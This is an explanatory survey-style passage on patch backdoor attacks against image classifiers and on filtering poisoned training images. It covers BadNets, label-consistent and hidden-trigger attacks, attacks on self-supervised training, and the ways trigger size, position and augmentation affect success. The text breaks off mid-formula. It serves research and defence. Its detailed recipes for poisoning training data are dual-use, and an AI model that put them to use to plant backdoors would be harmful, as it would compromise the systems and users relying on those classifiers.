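# Patch-based backdoor attacks on image classifiers and the filtering of poisoned training images

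## What is a patch backdoor, and how is its success measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in the classifier. The classifier still works normally on ordinary pictures, but it gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In a patch backdoor, the trigger is a small square or sticker that typically covers a few per cent of the picture. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them.

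An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding altered images to a classifier's training data, without touching the classifier itself. Image collections gathered in bulk from the web are hard to guard against this. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) give the example of SEER, a model trained on one billion public Instagram images. They are sure that nobody checked those images for tampering, since that would take about as much work as labelling them all.

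### Training with and without labels

A neural network turns the pixel values of an image into a list of probabilities, one for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. It computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic with adjustable constants called weights, often millions of them. In supervised learning, every training image has a label that names its class. The training program repeatedly runs the images through the network, computes how far the probabilities are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Afterwards, the developer measures accuracy on a validation set of labelled images that were not used in training.

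The last layer before the answer produces the image's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image inside the network. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) worked with a small network whose embeddings have only 64 numbers. An embedding can be thought of as a position in space, where images that the network treats alike lie close together and a class forms a cloud of points.

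Self-supervised learning trains a network to produce embeddings without labels, using a task made from the images themselves. In the methods that Saha and colleagues focus on, the training program makes two randomly altered copies of an image, such as two different crops, and adjusts the weights to bring their embeddings closer together. Some methods also push the embeddings of different images apart. The trained network places similar-looking images near each other but does not label them. To get a classifier, the developer freezes the network's weights and trains a linear classifier, a single layer, on top with a modest number of labelled images. Saha and colleagues used 1% or 10% of the labelled training images in ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes. Those labelled images were clean, but the backdoor still worked because it was in the frozen network.

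### Triggers and poisoned images

A poisoned image is a training image to which the attacker has added the trigger, and the target class is the class the attacker wants the classifier to assign to triggered images. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker pastes the trigger on images of other classes and labels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images belong to the target class and keep their correct labels. If the training images have no labels, the attacker pastes the trigger on images of the target class and relies on the trigger and the class appearing together.

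The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the whole training set. Some papers instead give the poisoned share of the target class, which is a much larger number for the same attack. *SAGE* (2026) tests a filter on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. It poisons 10% of one class, or 1% of the training set. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 10% of one class is only 0.1% of the set. Saha and colleagues poisoned about 650 images in ImageNet-100, which was half of one class but only 0.5% of the set.

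Not every trigger is a patch. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the difference as two formulas. A patch turns an image x into

(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t,

where t is the trigger, m is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it and leaves the others alone. A blended trigger gives (1 − α)x + αt, with α between 0 and 1, and so mixes a faint second picture into every pixel. Other whole-image triggers bend the image slightly or add a wave pattern. Dey and Islam compared a patch with a wave on images of 1,024 pixels: the patch changed 9 pixels, by as much as 199 of 255 brightness steps, while the wave changed 951 pixels by 6 steps at most.

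The distinction matters because a defence against one kind can fail against the other. When Gao and colleagues trained networks on images with deliberately displaced pixels, a patch's success rate on test images fell from 100% to 3%, and ordinary accuracy fell by about ten points. The same training worked poorly against a blended trigger.

A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is an image altered slightly so that an honestly trained classifier gets it wrong. Making an adversarial example requires no access to training, but the attacker has to search for an alteration that exploits a weakness the model already has. Gu and colleagues liken such weaknesses to bugs in non-malicious models. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can therefore choose almost any pattern in advance. However, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards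 institute, that require control of both training data and test data.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

In most of this literature, the attacker only supplies data. Saha and colleagues describe an attacker who posts poisoned images on the web and waits for a scraper to collect them. This attacker has no control over training and does not need to know anything about the network or its settings. For labelled data, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, describe a malicious contributor who can alter some of the images he submits and, if the attack requires it, their labels. Both attackers want the model to assign images with the trigger to the target class while remaining as accurate as before on ordinary images, so that nobody becomes suspicious.

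The defender has the full training set and runs the training, but does not know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate, or whether any images are poisoned. A usable defence must therefore do little damage to a clean data set. Other assumptions differ. Yang and colleagues give the defender a reference set of labelled images known to be free of poison, by default 30 per class, or 3,000 for a data set with 100 classes. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) give the defender neither trusted images nor labels.

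Gu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, one who trains the network. The user either pays an outside firm to train it or downloads a finished one. The attacker can add poisoned images, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. The user receives only the model, so they cannot filter out the poisoned images. Filtering is a defence for people who train on data they do not trust.

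The obvious check, measuring accuracy on a validation set, fails in both situations because the validation images lack the trigger, and a backdoored model does well on such images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports results for simple classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The attack succeeded on at least 96.7% of triggered images in every condition, while accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. NIST notes that cruder poisoning, meant to ruin a model's accuracy across the board, usually does show up in such checks. A defender who had the trigger could find the backdoor within minutes by pasting it on the validation images. Researchers can do this because they made the trigger themselves, so every measure below that involves triggered images is a laboratory measure.

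### Measuring the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a model classifies correctly, and patched accuracy is the same share after the experimenter pastes the trigger on all of them. Target errors are test images of other classes that the model assigns to the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test images outside the target class that are target errors when they carry the trigger.

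Tejankar and colleagues trained a large network on ImageNet-100 without labels, once on the clean set and once with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and added a linear classifier to each version.

| | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 70.5% | 70.6% |
| Patched accuracy | 64.6% | 46.9% |
| Target errors with trigger | 27.2 | 1,708.9 |
| ASR | 0.5% | 34.5% |

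The test set has 5,000 images, 50 for each of the 100 classes. The 50 images in the target class cannot be target errors, which leaves 4,950 that can. An average of 1,708.9 target errors is therefore a rate of 34.5%. The counts have decimals because they are averages over five evaluation runs and ten choices of target class.

Clean accuracy does not reveal the attack. Patched accuracy does, but it understates the effect. Even the clean model loses about six points when a patch covers part of each picture. The backdoored model loses a further 17.7 points, or about 885 images, but its target errors rise by nearly 1,700. On net, about half of the additional target errors are therefore images that the clean model also misclassified, but as some other class. These errors raise ASR without lowering patched accuracy.

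ASR does not fall to zero when there is no backdoor, because any classifier mistakes some images for the target class. Dey and Islam measured this baseline on networks trained with correct labels, which classified 0.1% of truck images with the trigger as deer and 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats. Depending on the classes, an ASR of 6% after a defence could mean that the backdoor is completely gone or that it survived.

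Definitions of attack success rate also vary. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) and *SAGE* exclude images of the target class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, does not exclude them. On a test set with ten equal classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% under that formula because it would correctly classify the target-class images.

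A low ASR is informative only alongside clean accuracy, because a model can have a low ASR and still misclassify many ordinary images. *SAGE* reports that another filter, FLARE, had the lowest ASR against three of four attacks, but models trained after its use classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary images correctly, compared with at least 92.8% after *SAGE*'s own filter. Many papers omit clean accuracy. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that roughly 65% of those from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported ASR, but only about 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy.

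### Filtering in three steps

A filter removes poisoned images from the training set without repairing the backdoored model. The defender first trains a model on the unfiltered, suspect data, then uses that model to search for poisoned images, removes any they find, and trains a new model on the remainder. Tejankar and colleagues describe this procedure for PatchSearch, their filter for unlabelled images, and many filters for labelled data work in a similar way.

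The first model can be discarded, and its backdoor is useful because a network that reacts strongly to the trigger can help locate it. Tejankar and colleagues therefore choose a type of model that is easy to attack for this step. The final model can have a different architecture and a different training method.

A filter can miss poisoned images and remove clean ones. Recall is the share of poisoned images that the filter removes, precision is the share of removed images that were poisoned, and the false removal rate is the share of clean training images that the filter removes. When few images are poisoned, even a very low false removal rate can mean poor precision. Against a patch attack on 1% of CIFAR-10, the filter of Yang and colleagues had a recall of 98.2% and a false removal rate of 1.02%. It removed about 491 of the 500 poisoned images and 505 of the 49,500 clean ones, so roughly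 half of the removed images were clean. Most defenders would accept this trade-off. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) argues for accepting it because a missed poisoned image can do far more harm than the loss of a few clean ones from a large set.

The term "false positive" has two meanings in this literature. Saha and colleagues and Tejankar and colleagues use it for a trained classifier's mistakes on test images. In papers on filters for labelled data, it usually means a clean training image that the filter has flagged. For example, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 3.46% on CIFAR-10 with no poison present, or 1,731 of 50,000 clean images. Because the two quantities are unrelated, we use "target errors" for the classifier's mistakes and "false removal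 rate" for the share of clean images flagged by the filter.

Retraining a network on the filtered data is a better test of a filter than detection scores. Yang and colleagues did this for several attacks on CIFAR-10, and the ASR averaged 0.54%. When they instead removed the same number of images from each class at random, the ASR was 93.56%, so the smaller training set does not explain the filter's success. Dey and Islam compared two methods of finding corrupted training examples in an attack that falsifies only labels, and retrained a network after each. For dogs mislabelled as cats, the method with the better detection score left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place.

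## How does a patch in labelled training images take control of a classifier?

To poison an image x, the attacker applies the patch formula given earlier, written here with Δ for the trigger and m for the mask:

x' = m·Δ + (1 − m)·x,

The attacker then labels x' as the target class and adds it to the training set. The training program handles it like any other image.

### Why training ties the patch to the label

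Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, write the goal of training on a poisoned set as a sum of two parts. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(x'), target class) over the poisoned images,

where f is the network with weights θ and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's probabilities move away from the label. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. The network computes a score for each class before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the slope of this loss with respect to the labelled class's score is p − 1. An image that the network gets badly wrong has a slope near −1 and pulls hard on the weights. An image that it already classifies with confidence has a slope near 0 and hardly affects them.

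Suppose the attacker pastes the patch on a photograph of a frog and labels it "bird". The network gives "bird" a low probability, so the image strongly affects the weight updates. Learning to classify frogs as birds would reduce the loss on this image, but it would increase the loss on the correctly labelled frogs, which are nearly all of the 5,000 frog images in CIFAR-10's training set. Learning to treat the patch as evidence for "bird" reduces the loss on every poisoned image at once and barely affects the loss on clean images, because none of them contains the patch.

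The patch is also easier to learn than the object. Birds differ in pose, colour and background, whereas the patch has the same pixels every time. It is small enough for the filters of a convolutional neural network (CNN) to detect. These filters are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image to find local patterns. If the attacker pastes the patch on frogs, ships and trucks and labels them all "bird", the patch is the only feature those images share.

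In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) needed only about 75 mislabelled images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 0.15%, to plant a highly effective backdoor. They also trained a network on poisoned images that were correctly labelled but altered to be hard to recognise. The loss on these images was as low as on clean images, or lower, but it stayed high throughout training when measured without the patch, so the network was classifying them correctly mainly because of the patch. When they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the network misclassified ordinary test images of that class because it had come to depend on the patch to recognise the class.

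### The BadNets experiments

Much of the later work builds on experiments that Gu and colleagues published in 2017, which showed that a standard network can contain a backdoor without any change to its architecture. The attacker in these experiments ran the training and sometimes adjusted its settings, so the results do not show what poisoned data can do alone.

The first tests used MNIST digits and a small CNN that reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image. In the single-target attacks, Gu and colleagues labelled patched copies of one digit as another, trying all 90 possible pairs. With the one-pixel trigger, at most 0.09% of patched images did not get the attacker's label. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some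 cases fell slightly. In a harder version, the network was trained to label every patched digit as the next one up, so that a patched 3 became a 4. This required it to recognise both the digit and the trigger, and it failed on 0.56% of patched images.

The second set of tests used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that detects signs and classifies them as stop, speed limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The three backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of patched stop signs as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. In the network backdoored with the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3%,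 which a user who knew what accuracy to expect for each class might have noticed.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one sign, so the result shows that a physical trigger can work but not how often.

A comparison of each neuron's average output on clean and patched images found three groups of neurons in the backdoored sign network's last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. The digit networks had filters for the trigger in their first layer, but the sign networks did not, perhaps because signs and their triggers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its trigger detector over several layers.

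These neurons still affected the network after it was retrained for a different task. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored US network and retrained the remaining layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on patched ones. A Swedish network built the same way from a US network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The patch therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network, compared with 2.5 in the other. When the input weights of the trigger neurons were multiplied by ten before retraining, accuracy fell to 49.7% on patched images and 71.3% on clean ones. An attacker who only supplies data could not make this change, but the result confirms that those neurons carry the backdoor.

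### False labels and correct labels

*Sleeper Agent* (2021) points out that the poisoned images in a dirty-label attack are often easy to identify because they are labelled with the wrong class and have a visible patch. Even a crude ranking can reduce the number of images a person has to check. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, from highest loss to lowest. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, whereas 300 images picked at random would include fewer than one on average. A person who checks the top 300 will find several obviously wrong labels, all on images with the same square patch.

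Comparing pictures with their labels doesn't reveal a clean-label attack, because a poisoned picture labelled "bird" does show a bird. A reviewer would have to notice the patch and recognise it as an attack.

Correct labels also make the attack harder. The network can recognise the bird without the patch, so p soon approaches 1 and the image has little further effect on the weights before the patch has gained much influence. When Turner and colleagues pasted the patch only on correctly labelled images, the attack mostly failed. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

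However, Gao and colleagues report an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 checkerboard patch on correctly labelled images, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. That is only 250 images, so the number of poisoned images does not explain the disagreement. The two groups trained their networks differently, and Gao and colleagues used a single target class, but it is unclear which difference matters. Defenders therefore cannot rely on correct labels to make a plain patch harmless.

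Turner and colleagues' solution, the label-consistent attack, is to alter the poisoned images slightly so that a network has trouble recognising the object while a person still sees it clearly. The images then keep influencing the weights during training, and using the patch is again the easiest way to reduce the loss. With 75 such images, the better of their two methods achieved an attack success rate above 50% for half of the target classes. The plain clean-label attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 images. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change.

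Making the poisoned images harder to classify helps the attack only up to a point. A little random noise strengthened it, but a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that if the noise destroys the object, the classifier can fit the training images by learning only a weak link between patch and label, which is not enough to override a clearly visible object at test time.

A hidden-trigger attack keeps the patch out of the training set. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) made poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class and are correctly labelled, but have embeddings close to those of patched images from another class, the source class. A classifier that learns to put the poisoned images in the target class will tend to put patched source images there too, even though none appeared in the training set. Checking the labels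 or searching for visible patches would not reveal the poisoned images.

One test of this attack used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, 100 poisoned images were added to 800 clean images of the target class, and the last layer of a two-class classifier was trained. Accuracy on ordinary images was 98.2%. Accuracy on patched source images was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a classifier trained on clean data. With 20 classes, the attack success rate was 69.3% for images from one chosen source class and 30.7% when the patch was meant to work on images from every class.

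The attack depends on the embeddings staying roughly where the attacker expects them. In a variant of the two-class test, patched accuracy was 50.4% when the victim trained one layer and 64.6% when the victim trained three, so the attack was weaker when the victim retrained more layers. *Sleeper Agent* reports that this method does not work on networks trained from scratch, and presents another hidden-trigger attack that does work on them.

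### Newer tests: simple classifiers and vision transformers

A patch backdoor does not require a deep network. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (presented in March 2026 and posted in September) tested three older kinds of classifier: logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which both compute a weighted sum of the pixels for each class, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The authors pasted a 3×3 white square in the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images and labelled these images class 0. The table shows the resulting ASR.

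| Data set and classifier | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 96.7% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |

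A linear classifier can implement this backdoor by giving large weights to nine pixels. The random forest had the best clean accuracy on both data sets, yet the attack worked on it almost every time, so a more accurate model is not necessarily safer. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 points, for the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST at a poisoning rate of 20%. The study gives little information about how many poisoned images an attacker needs, because even the lowest rate, 400 images, works nearly every time. The square was also always in the same position, which makes the attack easier.

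Vision transformers (ViTs), which have replaced CNNs in many uses, cut the picture into square tiles, often of 16×16 pixels, and compute a list of numbers for each. In every layer, a step called self-attention lets each tile's numbers depend on those of all the others, however far apart the tiles are. The literature also calls these tiles "patches", but they are unrelated to the trigger patch.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) poisoned ImageNet with 600 images, or 0.05% of the set, and trained the last layer of a standard ViT on it. The attack success rate (ASR) was 69.6% for a dirty-label attack and 61.4% for the hidden-trigger attack. Clean accuracy was 78.8% and 79.0% respectively, compared with 79.1% without poison. The ASRs count only images from one source class per experiment, so they are not directly comparable with rates over all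 classes. The hidden-trigger attack had an ASR of 35% to 55% on three CNNs and 38% to 84% on three transformers. These ranges overlap too much to call either family safer.

The same study found that the trigger dominates a transformer's decision and that a defender can locate it. Subramanya and colleagues computed which region of a test image contributed most to the ViT's answer and covered it with a black square. This cut the ASR of the hidden-trigger attack from 61.4% to 16.4%. It did not help on ResNet-50, a CNN, where the ASR went from 34.8% to 37.2%.

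Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the trigger inside the network, much as Gu and colleagues had looked for trigger neurons. They passed pairs of clean and triggered images through a backdoored ViT and averaged the difference between their internal values in a given layer. Scaled to length 1, this average gives a direction r in the network's internal space. Replacing each relevant weight matrix W with W − r rᵀW prevents those weights from writing anything along r. Across 33 backdoored models, some with whole-image triggers and others with patches, this reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy from 82.8% to 82.0%. A single direction can therefore account for most of a backdoor's effect. Finding that direction requires the trigger, so the method is a way to study backdoors rather than a defence.

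### Rate, size, position and augmentation

More poisoned images make a stronger backdoor, but no fixed poisoning rate separates success from failure. In the two-class tests of Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, accuracy on patched images under an ordinary dirty-label attack fell from 55.5% with 50 poisoned images to 22.3% with 400. With the hidden trigger, it fell from 60.5% to 21.4%. Karayalçin and colleagues used ViTs from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public test suite that covers poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, and found that some had an ASR of only about 40% to 70% at a rate of 1%. Yet 0.15% was enough to backdoor Turner and colleagues' CNN, and models trained on image-text pairs can be vulnerable at even lower rates. The number of images a rate represents also depends on the size of the data set: 0.05% of ImageNet is 600 images, eight times as many as 0.15% of CIFAR-10.

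A larger patch makes the attack more effective. On images of 224×224 pixels, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash found that accuracy on patched images was 63.0% with a patch 15 pixels wide, 43.7% with 30 pixels and 11.8% with 60 pixels, which is about 7% of the picture. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the patch covering the object. But in a two-class test, hiding the object should only push accuracy towards 50%, so most of the drop to 11.8% is probably due to the backdoor.

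The patch's contrast also affects how many poisoned images the attacker needs. When Turner and colleagues made the patch fainter, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough, but 300 were. The attacker can use a faint patch in the training set, where someone might see it, and the full-strength patch at test time. Whenever the faint patch had an ASR above 20%, the full-strength patch raised it to nearly 100%.

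The position of the patch can strongly affect whether an attack on a CNN works. Liu and colleagues trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 trigger in one place, then tested the trigger in all 900 possible positions. The attack worked only in the original position, and even a shift of a few pixels disabled it. The average attack success rate (ASR) over all positions was about 10%. They also trained a ViT on ImageNet with a trigger covering one tile at the centre, and its average ASR over all 196 tiles was 99.3%. They attribute the difference to self-attention. However, backdoors in transformers do not always work across positions. In their later comparison of attacks on ViTs, a standard BadNets patch had an ASR of at least 97.8% in its original position on four data sets but averaged only 1.2% to 14.5% over all positions.

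*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) proposes a simple defence based on this sensitivity, which is to flip or rescale each test image before classifying it so that the trigger no longer matches the one in training. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) adds that standard attacks should fail for the same reason when the trigger is a photographed object, but that an attacker can prevent this by varying the trigger during training. The Post-it test fits this account, because the traffic signs in the training images already varied in size and angle, and so did the triggers on them.

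Many developers use augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of each image, usually to improve accuracy. Augmentation can move the patch or cut it off. Random flips and crops of two pixels made Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack essentially ineffective when the patch was in one corner. But augmentation made the attack stronger when the patch was copied into all four corners, because a flip then changed nothing and a crop always left some of the trigger visible. Turner and colleagues suspect that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, so the network relies more on the patch. Gao and colleagues' plain patch also had an attack success rate of 100% despite random flips and crops.

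Stronger distortion weakens the attack but also lowers clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues randomly displaced the pixels of their training images and tested this on the same attack. A moderate displacement reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 45.0% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 83.7%. A larger one reduced them to 9.9% and 80.5%. With the largest displacement, clean accuracy fell to 63.9%, while the ASR rose slightly to 14.2%.

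## How can a patch take control when the training images have no labels?

When training images are labelled, a network learns to rely on a patch because the patch helps it predict the label. Self-supervised training uses no labels, and the resulting network has no class outputs. The network can still learn to rely on a patch, because the training task favours any feature that two altered copies of an image share.

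### Training on two views

The literature calls each altered copy of an image a view. Besides cropping the image, the training program flips it at random and changes its colours. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, give a common form of the loss:

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) ) ]

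Here f(x) and f(x⁺) are the embeddings of the two views, and the sum runs over views x⁻ of other images. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The dot product f(x)·f(x⁺) is large when the two embeddings point the same way, so training can lower the loss by pulling the embeddings of one image's two views together or by pushing those of different images apart.

Saha and colleagues attacked three methods of this family. MoCo v2 pulls views of the same image together and pushes each view away from a stored queue of 65,536 embeddings of other images. BYOL only pulls. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) note in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* that it works without pushing because it uses two unequal networks and passes the training signal through only one of them. MSF extends BYOL by also pulling each view towards the nearest neighbours of the other view.

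All three train the network to ignore what differs between the views, such as framing or colour, and to keep what the views share, including any patch that appears in both.

### The attack on ImageNet-100

Saha and colleagues pasted the patch at random positions on images of the target class, trained a model without labels, and then fitted a linear classifier on clean images. *FIDA* (2026), a paper on attacks against face recognition, credits this work with exposing the weakness of unlabelled data.

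The main experiment used ImageNet-100 and ResNet-18, a small CNN. Each patch was a random 4×4 grid of colours enlarged to 50×50 pixels, about 5% of a 224×224 image. About 650 training images carried the patch, which is the 0.5% poisoning rate mentioned earlier. Saha and colleagues repeated this for ten pairs of target class and trigger, and fitted each linear classifier on 1% of the labelled images. The table shows the number of target errors on patched test images, out of a possible 4,950.

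| Training method | Clean network, average | Backdoored network, average | Backdoored network, range over ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 22.8 | 461.1 | 96–1,480 |
| BYOL | 15.4 | 1,442.3 | 289–3,682 |
| MSF | 13.0 | 830.2 | 14–2,520 |
| Jigsaw | 47.4 | 57.6 | 5–88 |
| RotNet | 48.8 | 62.8 | 13–154 |

The averages correspond to attack success rates of about 9% for MoCo v2, 29% for BYOL and 17% for MSF. Average clean accuracy did not fall for any of the three.

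The results vary widely between pairs of target class and trigger. With "gas mask" as the target class, BYOL's target errors reached 74% of the possible total. With "Rottweiler", MSF made 14 target errors, one fewer than the clean network, but BYOL made 966, so the outcome also depends on the training method. Because each class had its own trigger, it is impossible to tell how much of the variation comes from the class and how much from the trigger.

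Giving the victim more clean labels made the attack stronger. When Saha and colleagues fitted the linear classifier on 10% of the labelled images instead of 1%, average target errors rose to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF. The frozen network places patched images near the target class, and a classifier that locates that class more accurately probably assigns more of those images to it.

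The attack weakens quickly as the number of poisoned images falls. With MoCo v2, target errors averaged 1,683 when every image of the target class carried the patch, a poisoning rate of 1%. At half that rate they averaged 461, and at 0.05%, or roughly 65 images, they were close to the level of a clean network. Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack worked for half of its target classes with 75 images, but it used a different data set and images altered to strengthen the attack, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

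### Methods that do not compare views

Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains it to recognise how far an image has been rotated. Neither method trains the network to produce similar features for two views of the same image, and the attack barely raised the number of images misclassified as the target class. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack depends on training for that similarity.

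Another possible reason is that the Jigsaw and RotNet networks represented the target class too poorly to associate a patch with it. With 1% of the labels, they classified only about 20% of ordinary images correctly, against 50% to 60% for the two-view methods. The poisoned RotNet network did react to the patch, but without connecting it to the target class. With 10% of the labels, accuracy on patched images was 34.6% for the clean network and 26.6% for the poisoned one, while target errors stayed at around 30.

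Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in images with most of the tiles hidden, are a better comparison because they were about 64% accurate on ordinary images. The attack raised their average target errors only from 13 to 82. However, a linear classifier worked badly on these networks, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on clean labelled images, which may have weakened the backdoor. They leave open whether the fine-tuning or the lack of paired views explains the small increase.

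### Where the patched images end up

Saha and colleagues mapped the embeddings of a backdoored MoCo v2 network in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The map contained 500 clean test images from ten classes and 50 patched ones. The patched images gathered near the target class, whereas in a clean network they were spread almost evenly. Maps for BYOL and MSF looked similar. This clustering accounts for the target errors, because a linear classifier divides the embedding space into regions and the patched images land in or near the target class's region.

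A test on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is consistent with this explanation. Saha and colleagues put the patch on every Rottweiler image, 0.1% of the training set, and the number of test images misclassified as Rottweilers rose from 52 to 1,013. That is only about 2% of the test images, but many others were misclassified as similar classes. The five classes that gained the most errors were all dog breeds. When they spread the patch over ten kinds of cat instead, five of the ten classes with the most errors were cats. The patch moves an image into a region of the embedding space, and the errors are spread among the classes there.

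### Must the patch be in both views?

Saha and colleagues favour an explanation in which the patch is in both views of a training image. Because the patch looks almost the same every time, the network can easily use it to match the views, and so develops a strong detector for it. The patch occurs only with the target class, so the network learns it as part of that class's usual context. Saha and colleagues also considered another explanation, based on the fact that a random crop sometimes cuts the patch out of only one view. Training would then pull the embedding of the patched view towards that of the unpatched one, which could tie the patch directly to the object.

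They compared the two explanations by changing how MoCo v2 received the poisoned images. One view, chosen at random, came from the patched image and the other from a clean copy of the same image. Average target errors dropped from 461 to 52, not far above the clean network's 23. In a further variant, they added patched images from random classes with the patch in both views, to give the network a reason to detect the patch anyway, and target errors were 47.

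The experiment therefore shows that views with and without the patch, taken from the same image, are not enough to produce this attack. This is likely because the patch then differs between the views, and training teaches the network to ignore such differences. The favoured explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiment shows that the attack needs the patch in both views but not what the network does with it. The experiment also covers only MoCo v2. Saha and colleagues say only that their attack "probably" does not exploit pairs in which just one view has the patch.

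Two other results support parts of the hypothesis. In one, Saha and colleagues pasted the patch on 5% of the training images regardless of class, so it had no particular class to become associated with. Accuracy on patched images was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean network. One of the five triggers accounted for nearly two thirds of this drop. The targeted attack caused about the same drop with a tenth as many poisoned images.

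If both views must contain the trigger, an attack should fail when cropping or blurring destroys it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) describes CTRL, which hides a faint frequency pattern in the whole image. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), Chen, Gui and colleagues found that CTRL had an ASR of at most 4.7% on ImageNet-100 with four training methods. On CIFAR-10 its ASR was 11% to 22%, rising to between 40% and 81% when they left blurring out of the training. The figures depend on the set-up. Li and colleagues reported 42% to 48% on ImageNet-100 with a similar trigger at twice the poisoning rate.

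In the two-view experiment, the clean and patched views came from the same photograph, so the target object was often in both. The network could match the views by the object and ignore the patch. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) argues that a backdoor forms when one view contains the target object and the other contains the trigger. If those views have little else in common, the network can no longer match them while ignoring the trigger. The experiment did not cover this case, which later attacks use.

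### Why a stronger trigger can work less well

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* puts the link between trigger and object into a formula. It treats the embedding of a poisoned image as a mixture of the object x and the trigger r, with weight α on the trigger. The similarity of the two views is then

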